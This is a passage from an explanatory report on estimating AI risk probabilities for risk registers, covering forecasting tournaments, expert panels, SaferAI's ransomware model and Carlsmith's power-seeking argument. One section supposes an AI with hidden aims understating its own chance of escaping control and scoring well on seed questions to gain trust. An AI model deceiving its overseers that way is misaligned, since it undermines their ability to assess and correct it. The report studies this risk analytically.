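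The new form both asked for odds and gave examples, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the drop. Karger's team later removed the lowest examples from the list and found that several people had been picking the lowest number listed. Those people probably meant "very unlikely" and took the number from the page, so their 1 in 15 million is no more a considered estimate than the 5% was.

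The response format may also account for some of the 5%. In Zihlmann (2026), *Compressed Beliefs*, people's answers drift towards an equal split across the available options, as in the earlier model of the MIT panel's five boxes. Zihlmann asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. The average answer was 38% for those given a yes-or-no question, where an equal split is 50%, and 22% for those who divided 100% among the four ranks, where an equal split is 25%.

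These two averages are enough to estimate both the strength of the pull and the belief behind it.

Weight on the equal split = (38 − 22) / (50 − 25) = 0.64

Belief = (38 − 0.64 × 50) / (1 − 0.64) = about 17%

So people who looked overconfident on the yes-or-no form may have been underconfident. The calculation assumes that the pull toward fifty-fifty is equally strong on both forms, and a weight of 0.64 is probably far too high for experts answering questions in their own field. But a much weaker pull would still badly distort estimates of rare events. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible but puts a weight of only 0.1 on fifty-fifty would answer 5%, the same as the public's median.

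A company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With the same weight of 0.1, an engineer who believes an AI control failure has a 1% chance of happening next year will write down 5.9%. The monitoring tool in the earlier example is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 2%, so the company would buy it only because of the form.

It is not known how strongly any of this affects experts and superforecasters. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" form on either group. Both groups are probably less affected than the public, because superforecasters use probabilities constantly and many of the experts arrived with settled opinions. But the tournament did expose them to anchors, since its briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%.

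There is little other work on the "1 in X" question. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, found that asking how many slopes or days out of 100 would see an avalanche produced lower answers than asking for a percentage, but only in some cases. The answer slider accepted only whole numbers, so answers could not have dropped to one in a million. Karger also described an experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, that tests which question formats produce the most accurate small probabilities. After a few hundred participants, some formats seemed to do better than others, but he did not yet trust the result.

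A register owner can copy Karger's suggestion for testing question formats. Rare events such as deaths by lightning have known rates, so an analyst can ask about them in several formats and see which one gets the most accurate answers from a particular panel. The analyst should then ask the AI question in that format, and again in another. If an expert answers 3% in one format and 1 in 5,000 in the other, neither number should go in the register yet.

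### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports forecasters' scores on them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

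Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
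| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions are related, since AI improved faster than people expected and this affected all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were unrelated. If we count them as a single question of average difficulty, the odds in the experts' favour are about 3 to 1.

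On the climate questions, experts were less accurate than superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger error on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in the technology they study, which would explain why they made smaller errors than superforecasters on AI but larger ones on hydrogen.

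Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. But they did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend formula, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

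The simple formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. For the same reason, a risk manager can learn only so much from the scores. A forecaster who expects nothing unusual to happen can score well on such questions, but will be wrong when the kind of failure that the register exists for occurs.

### Choosing judges by their record

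The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view on whether AI will kill everyone. These results therefore do not support identifying the best short-run forecasters and adopting their view of the long-run risk.

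Forecasting skill may still be relevant to such judgments. The participants were all fairly good forecasters with similar scores, so a real relationship would have been hard to see. Karger had also warned in advance that the short-run questions might not separate the two camps. People who disagreed enormously about 2100 often gave similar forecasts for the next few years, and the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line.

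A later check of AI forecasts makes it harder to rely on a general forecasting record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most but also underestimated progress. He forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and the best score was already 94% by September.

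So the superforecasters' record in geopolitics did not carry over well to AI, at least on the speed of progress. This does not show that the experts' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because revenue and test scores measure how well AI sells and what it can do, and a person can be right about both and wrong about whether it will escape control. Still, the superforecasters' low figure seems to depend partly on expecting slow progress. When they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their median probability of extinction by 2100.

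Testing judges is easier to justify for a company's register than for forecasts about 2100, because the register entry covers one year, which is about the range over which superforecasters earned their reputation. A test can also screen out people who forecast as badly as the average member of the public. Given the tournament's results, a company should not use small differences in score to choose between two competent people who disagree. It would gain more by taking the median of several people's forecasts. The test should include questions about AI and compare the candidates' forecasts with those of a formula that continues the trend.

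When a decision depends on which group is right, Karger advises running the calculation with both groups' figures. If a safeguard is worth buying even at the lower figure, there is no need to resolve the disagreement. The board should know if the safeguard is worth buying only at the higher figure.

### LEAP and the speed of progress

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, participants estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members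 of the public.

Here the superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for human extinction and six times theirs for the death of a tenth of humanity. The participants and questions differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the groups seem to disagree mostly about extreme outcomes. That is encouraging for risk registers, since most of their entries concern less extreme outcomes.

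Assuming such an event happens at all, the panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the probability that it ever happens by 25% gives a rough probability for the next five years.

Experts: 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%

These are approximations, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a 60%, 10% and 25% chance of an early date. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in the survey, and their product is 15.5%. But the experts' individual products are 12%, 6.2% and 22.5%, with a median of 12%. The institute could calculate the actual median from the individual answers.

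The timing question was worth asking because assuming the same risk every year would have overstated the experts' near-term estimate. Under that assumption, their 62% by the end of 2050 would mean about 20% by the end of 2031, a quarter more than their own answers imply.

LEAP asked experts about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, and sought separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median expert's answers.

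| Over 10% of humanity dies because of AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the period closest to the one a risk register covers, the difference is more than twelvefold.

Splitting the question this way separates two disagreements that a single probability would combine: how fast AI will improve, and how dangerous that improvement would be. It also lets readers update the estimate without reconvening the panel. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and treats all other outcomes as slow progress, gets 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.08%, or 0.36% by 2030. If new evidence raises that 30% to 60%, the estimate rises to 0.63%.

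The gap between the columns reflects more than the effect of speed. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more Covid-19 deaths in a world with a mask mandate, even if masks work, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, a world of rapid AI progress may also have an arms race, which would account for some of the extra risk.

LEAP's median forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently, even under rapid progress. Losses reported to the FBI doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but a trend line was hard to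 beat in the 2022 tournament.

### Setting LEAP beside the MIT figures

A board that saw the MIT and LEAP results on the same page might think that one of the panels had made a mistake.

| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, dangerous capabilities | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | to September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| MIT, misalignment | the same | to September 2030 | about 17% (mean) |
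| LEAP experts | one AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to 2031 | about 15% (from medians) |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | over 10% of humanity dies because of AI | to 2030 | 1% (median) |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | the same | to 2030 | 0.08% (median) |

The gap between 21.5% and 1% comes mainly from different definitions. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, 800 times the deaths MIT's scale requires, and MIT's experts could also count a purely financial disaster. The same LEAP panel gave about 15% to the smaller event and between 0.08% and 1% to the larger one, so changing the definition changed the answer by a factor of 15 to 190.

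The smaller gap between MIT's figures and LEAP's 15% is more puzzling. LEAP's threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than MIT's million, and the financial thresholds are the same. LEAP's event can also result from any use of AI, while each MIT figure covers only one of 24 risks. These differences should make LEAP's number higher than MIT's.

Some differences in definition, however, would tend to raise MIT's estimates relative to LEAP's. MIT's scale includes harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the collapse of democracy. Its experts could add up losses over five years, while LEAP asked about a single event. MIT's experts also had to assume that nobody would add new safeguards, while LEAP's could allow for them. In its summary, MIT calls this scenario "current trajectories", but the current trajectory presumably includes some new safeguards.

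The choice of average could explain the rest of the gap on dangerous capabilities. The MIT figure is a mean, and the corresponding median is probably about 9% to 12%. That is below LEAP's 15%, as the definitions suggest it should be, but still high for one of 24 risks.

The format may also have contributed. MIT's five boxes may have pulled low beliefs up towards 20%. LEAP's 15% comes from two questions with different formats, and any pull towards the middle of the scale would have affected it differently. Nobody has measured either effect on these panels.

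The 2022 tournament and LEAP offer a better comparison for the effect of the panel, because both asked about AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, with nearly the same definition. The tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 12%. LEAP's experts gave 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Their overall figure presumably lies between those two, which would make the tournament figure 1.2 to 6 times as high. Some of the difference may reflect four years of news, but we would also expect it if the tournament attracted unusually worried experts.

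A single experiment could separate most of these causes. The institute could set a fixed end date for LEAP's smaller event, then ask a random half of its experts for the probability that the event happens and the other half to divide 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT could do the same with its own panel. Differences between the halves of a panel would be due to the question format, while the choice of experts would account for any difference between the two panels' answers in the same format.

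None of these figures is the probability of a control failure. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The event could therefore involve a criminal using AI to attack a hospital, or a faulty model doing exactly what its operators told it to do. To illustrate with an invented share, if a fifth of such events were control failures, the 15% would become 3% for the whole world through 2031.

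The wording of a LEAP question can matter as much as the forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the company had already released both models. A ministry wanting a probability for its own register could write an equally strict question, such as the one suggested earlier about AI agents disrupting an essential service for 100,000 people, and ask the institute to put it to the panel in every wave.

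## SaferAI's risk models and panels of language models

The 2022 tournament and LEAP mostly asked forecasters about whole outcomes, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. A panel can instead estimate the parts of an outcome separately, and a computer can then multiply the estimates. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built detailed risk models of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend it to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Experts supply the numbers through a procedure called the IDEA protocol.

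### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts first study the question and the evidence and write down their own answers. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert makes a second estimate alone, and the analyst combines the second estimates. Unlike a classic Delphi, the protocol lets experts talk to one another directly. The discussion is meant to uncover different readings of the question and facts that only one person knows, so the experts don't have to reach agreement.

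The protocol also has a set form for each question. Suppose a firm wants to know how many unauthorised actions its AI agents will take next year. Each expert gives four answers:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best estimate
4. their confidence, as a percentage, that the true number lies between the first two

Experts give their limits before their best estimate because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. They also choose their own confidence level because people asked for a 90% range usually make it far too narrow.

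The analyst then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert's best estimate is 30 unauthorised actions, with 60% confidence in a range of 10 to 80, the analyst gets a 90% range by multiplying each limit's distance from the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5. The new limits are 30 − 20 × 1.5 = 0 and 30 + 50 × 1.5 = 105. This scaling is only a convention, so an expert who is sure there will be at least a few unauthorised actions should have a chance to correct the zero.

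The fourth question works less well for the probability of a single event. The firm will eventually count its unauthorised actions, but nobody can observe whether the chance of one large failure in 2027 was between 1% and 5%. The protocol's practical guide, by the ecologist Victoria Hemming and colleagues, therefore drops the question for such events. SaferAI keeps it, which is reasonable for a step in a cyberattack that criminals attempt thousands of times a year. For most register entries, the question would add little.

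Much of the evidence for IDEA comes from ecology and public health. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four questions in three studies, in which specialists estimated disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. This is still overconfident, but less so than with the usual three questions, which fix the confidence level in advance. Hemming's team later asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved them further.

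Anca Hanea and colleagues used the protocol for geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. Estimates generally improved after discussion there too. But reconsidering a question can improve an estimate even without discussion, so comparing first and second answers exaggerates what the discussion contributed. These studies support IDEA as a way to run a panel, but their questions resolved within months, so they can't show that it produces accurate probabilities for events that have never happened.

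### A ransomware model in numbers

SaferAI's method has six steps. Analysts choose a scenario, split it into factors, and estimate each factor for a world without AI. They then pick measurable AI abilities that affect each factor, ask experts how the factors would change as those abilities improve, and simulate the total.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. The group steals the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. People direct the attack, so this is misuse and not a control failure, but SaferAI convened a human panel only for this scenario.

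Annual damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

These are the estimates without AI.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | given only for each step |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
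| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The researchers round the damage to $0.8 million per success and get 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year worldwide. Varying only the number of groups within its range would give a total between $10 million and $410 million.

The figure of ten groups is itself derived from several estimates. The researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates, which rent ransomware from larger operators, and took 200 of them to be groups of about ten people. They assumed that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in through a software flaw. The result is 9.3. The second 40% is especially uncertain, because the figures in the researchers' sources range from about 30% to 96% for roughly similar practices. Using 90%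 instead would more than double both the number of groups and the total damage.

The range around the estimate of 200 attempts looks too narrow at the top. The researchers weighed three figures: 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay motivated. The last two assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the probabilities of the model's own steps multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, those two figures become about 550 and 625, both above the model's upper limit of 500. The estimate of 200 may still be reasonable, because the researchers gave more weight to working capacity.

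They also checked the result against reported ransom payments. The model implies that these ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If every criminal affiliate earned at the same rate, the global total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This check is useful, but it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is recovery cost, which may be too high because it comes from a survey of firms about their most significant attack.

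The $102 million figure is a product of most likely values. Even if every input is right, the expected damage will be higher, because several of the ranges extend much further above the most likely value than below it. Murray and colleagues call multiplying such values statistically unsound and rely on simulation for their results.

Expert review offers some protection against bad inputs. In one test, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert without telling him. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the review works, at least for cyberattacks. However, the test involved only one reviewer and one model, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

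### What nine experts added

The researchers used two sets of hacking tests to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, experts considered an AI system that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimated, for example, the chance that a gang with full access to the system would get into the firm's network.

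The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give four answers for each of 50 combinations of ten factors and five levels of difficulty, or 200 numbers a round. The team left out factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because AI could hardly raise that chance. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. The exercise took about eight weeks and cost $10,000, which a large company could afford for one important entry but not for a whole register.

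The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many times. This is better than the bow-tie study's approach because it keeps each expert's answers together, so a pessimist's answers don't cancel out an optimist's. The draws from one expert's ranges are still independent of each other.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. They differed even more when the AI was more capable. The average of the simulated totals was above the middle half of the results because a minority of very high totals had a large influence on it. The MIT panel's averages had the same weakness.

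The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' knowledge. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group average averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value one third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave identical answers at every level of difficulty. With nine people, one such slip can noticeably change the average, so a facilitator should look for them before the second round.

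The results also depend on how well the tests represent real attacks. Neither test covers bargaining, for instance, so the researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, since the "current" AI in the study dates from late 2025. It solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

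### Is it better to ask about the parts?

A critic can object that you should describe the AI system to the experts and ask them directly for the annual damage. The experts may account for factors the model leaves out. For example, a profitable kind of attack attracts more criminals, while rising losses make firms spend more on defence. And if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. A model that uses only their answers about the parts doesn't show that disagreement, because the analyst's own assumptions determine how the parts are combined.

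SaferAI's researchers reply that a broad question leaves each expert picturing a different scenario. Experts interpret even narrow questions differently, but the group can find and fix these misunderstandings, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. Estimating the parts separately also shows where the risk comes from, which a single total can't do.

The reply is convincing about diagnosis but less so about accuracy. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step can make estimates less accurate. Experts may imagine a different mechanism for each small step, so the combined answer may not describe a coherent scenario. An expert who judges the whole step can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches on the same panel. A firm could do so with little extra effort by asking for the total first, then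 for the parts, and showing each expert the difference.

Older experiments suggest that splitting a quantity into factors helps with some estimates and hurts with others. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Splitting made the estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate otherwise. There is less evidence about probabilities, but Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues found in 1996 that people did better when they judged an event under several conditions and combined the answers than when they judged it directly.

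A rare AI failure is extreme and uncertain, so these results favour splitting the estimate into parts. But the method works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Someone who can't guess how many nappies a country uses may know roughly how many babies it has. It is less clear that anyone knows how likely an AI agent that has evaded one safeguard is to evade the next.

Small errors also compound along a chain of steps. In the ransomware model, nine steps can fail, and their chances of success multiply to 6.4%, so the average step succeeds about 74% of the time. If every step is 10% more likely to succeed than the experts think (81% instead of 74%), the total rises to 15%. If every step is 10% less likely, it falls to 2.5%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about a third. But experts who underestimate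 AI at one step will probably underestimate it at the others, so a register owner should expect a range closer to 2.5% to 15%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same kind of chain for loss of control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the claim that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises, and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

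| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
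| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently say whether the third premise is 40% or 50% likely. Reviewers of the report used the same structure and reached totals from far below 1% to over 70%.

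The main criticism is that a long list of premises makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, and they fail to account for how different the world would be if the earlier premises had come true. Someone who imagines a world where safe systems are much harder to build, yet companies have strong reasons to deploy AI anyway, might assign the last premises much higher probabilities than they did at first. The list can also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

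Reluctance to give high probabilities can't explain much of why Carlsmith's estimate is as low as 5%. If each of his answers was pulled a tenth of the way toward 50%, as in the earlier model of response formats, correcting for this raises the product only to 5.6%, because the correction lowers the two premises he put below 50%. Poor conditioning and missing routes are more serious worries.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, reversed Carlsmith's argument in 2022. He argued that survival requires many things to go right. If there are six of them, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all six go right is 0.8⁶, or 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster. The individual probabilities sound moderate, as Carlsmith's do, but they apply to the conditions for survival rather than disaster.

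This suggests a test for any chain in a register. The analyst should ask the panel what must happen for the failure to occur and, separately, what must happen for the firm to avoid it. The probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to 100%. If they don't, as with the 5% and 26% in these two examples, the panel's estimates need more work.

Carlsmith's estimate still has an advantage over a single number, because readers can change one premise and keep the rest. A reader who thinks that companies will train safe systems easily can lower the probability of the third premise. After the progress of the past two years, most readers would presumably raise the first premise well above 65%. Raising only that premise, to 95%, makes the product 7.5%.

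### What is still missing

Many of these problems remain open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Four people who work at SaferAI, including Malcolm Murray, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a self-assessment.

The biggest gap is validation, because the disasters these models describe have not happened and records of near misses are poor. The paper recommends testing parts of a model instead. For example, a trial could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, and analysts could compare the result with the panel's earlier estimate for that step. Sensitivity tests can also show which inputs hardly affect a model's results, but results that stay stable when inputs change can still be wrong.

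Another gap is that most current models, like the bow-tie study, assume that all their factors are independent of each other. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Asking experts about 45 pairs would exhaust them, and their answers might be so uncertain that using them would make the model worse, which is a good reason to keep a model small.

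The models also cover only selected scenarios. Jackson and colleagues say many of them are best read as lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound can justify buying a safeguard, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to deploy.

Analysts have no agreed list of the steps that lead to a control failure. SaferAI's cyber models use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics compiled from real incidents. No equivalent exists for loss of control, so two teams could break the same event into steps that cannot be compared. Murray and colleagues add that loss of control has no baseline "without AI". A firm can avoid part of this problem by modelling its own agents, whose permissions and safeguards it can list.

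Workshop participants favoured using several models with different structures. If two models disagree about the amount of damage but both rank one safeguard above another, the firm can still use that ranking. Participants also thought that new evidence should trigger updates, as well as a fixed schedule.

### Language models as panel members

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine risk models but had the resources for a human panel on only one. For the other eight, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

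Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because such differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total damage was in some cases over ten times the language model's. If the human experts are right, the other eight risk models may badly understate the danger.

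The shape of the ranges also affected the results. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the risk models showed late-2025 AI reducing the expected damage. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the format of the answers.

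*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language-model panels in cybersecurity, put simulated experts through several rounds in which they saw one another's reasons. The panels' estimates correlated with the real results on three benchmarks at 0.87 to 0.95. In one comparison, the language models were closer to one human panel than that panel was to another.

These are good results, but a correlation doesn't measure calibration. If the true rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, and a panel's estimates are 30%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is 20 percentage points too high. In a register, that kind of error matters most, because the difference between 1% and 3% can decide a purchase. Agreement with a human panel is also weak evidence if the human panels disagree with each other.

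Forecasting contests are a harder test because no one knows the answers when the forecasters reply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on questions from May to August 2026. The human team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

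A company now has little reason to exclude language models from a panel for forecasting badly. But the contests mostly cover news events that resolve within months, so success in them is only indirect evidence that the models can forecast rare AI failures, as is also true of superforecasters.

### One opinion counted many times

A language model can play a hundred experts as easily as five, but the hundred answers come from the same training. If the experts' errors all have the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, a panel of n experts is worth this many independent ones:

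n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the correlation is 0.3 among nine people and 0.8 among simulated experts. The nine people are then equivalent to 2.6 independent judges, while five simulated experts are equivalent to 1.2 and a hundred to only 1.25. SaferAI found that its simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and that a second round among them did not noticeably improve the estimates. A narrow spread among a hundred simulated experts should therefore never go into a register as evidence of certainty.

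Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An analyst could give more weight to the models that do best on seed questions, as Roger Cooke's method does with people. That would reduce the influence of a bad model, but it can't remove a mistake that all the models share.

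### Asking AI systems whether they will escape

A further problem arises when language models estimate how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Jackson and colleagues describe using language models to assess AI risk as circular, because the models are the same type of system as those they assess.

Some of this circularity is unintentional. A language model has been trained on Carlsmith's report, the superforecasters' estimates and much science fiction. If it outputs 5%, it may be repeating a widely published figure, and a register owner who counts that as a second opinion will count the same estimates twice. Its developer has also trained it to answer questions about its own safety in a certain way, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

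A model might also give a misleading answer on purpose. Suppose a trustworthy model would put the chance of an escape at 1%. A model with hidden aims would benefit from appearing safe, so it would also say 1%, and the listener couldn't tell from the answer which model gave it. Seed questions wouldn't reveal the difference either, because a deceptive model has no reason to lie about disease rates or oil prices, and a good score on those questions would only make its answer about escape more persuasive. Whether or not current models do this, the estimate is least reliable when a model has hidden aims, which is the case the register entry is about.

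Human experts have conflicts of interest too, especially if they work for AI companies, but a firm can ask about those and choose other people. It can't avoid the conflict by switching language models, because every language model is an AI system.

Language models can still help with such an entry by suggesting routes to failure that the panel has missed, pointing out contradictions in the experts' reasons, and estimating parts that the firm can check against its own records, such as how often an agent asks for more access than it needs. People should check the suggestions and supply the probability that an agent gets past its safeguards. If the firm also wants a language model's estimate of that probability, it should record the estimate separately and leave it out of the average.

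## Cooke's Classical Model and the evidence for weighting experts by performance

SaferAI's simulation weighted its nine experts equally, including the one who gave identical answers at every level of difficulty. A panel could instead give more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced in 1987. Experts answer seed questions as well as the questions that matter, and their scores on the seed questions determine their weights. The model is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests that hypothesis against data.

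### An elicitation on melting ice

*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes how researchers used the method in 2018 to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Computer models of ice sheets had serious limitations, so the organisers invited glaciologists to two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. The experts estimated the effects of snowfall, surface run-off and ice discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates between 2050 and 2300 and under two levels of warming.

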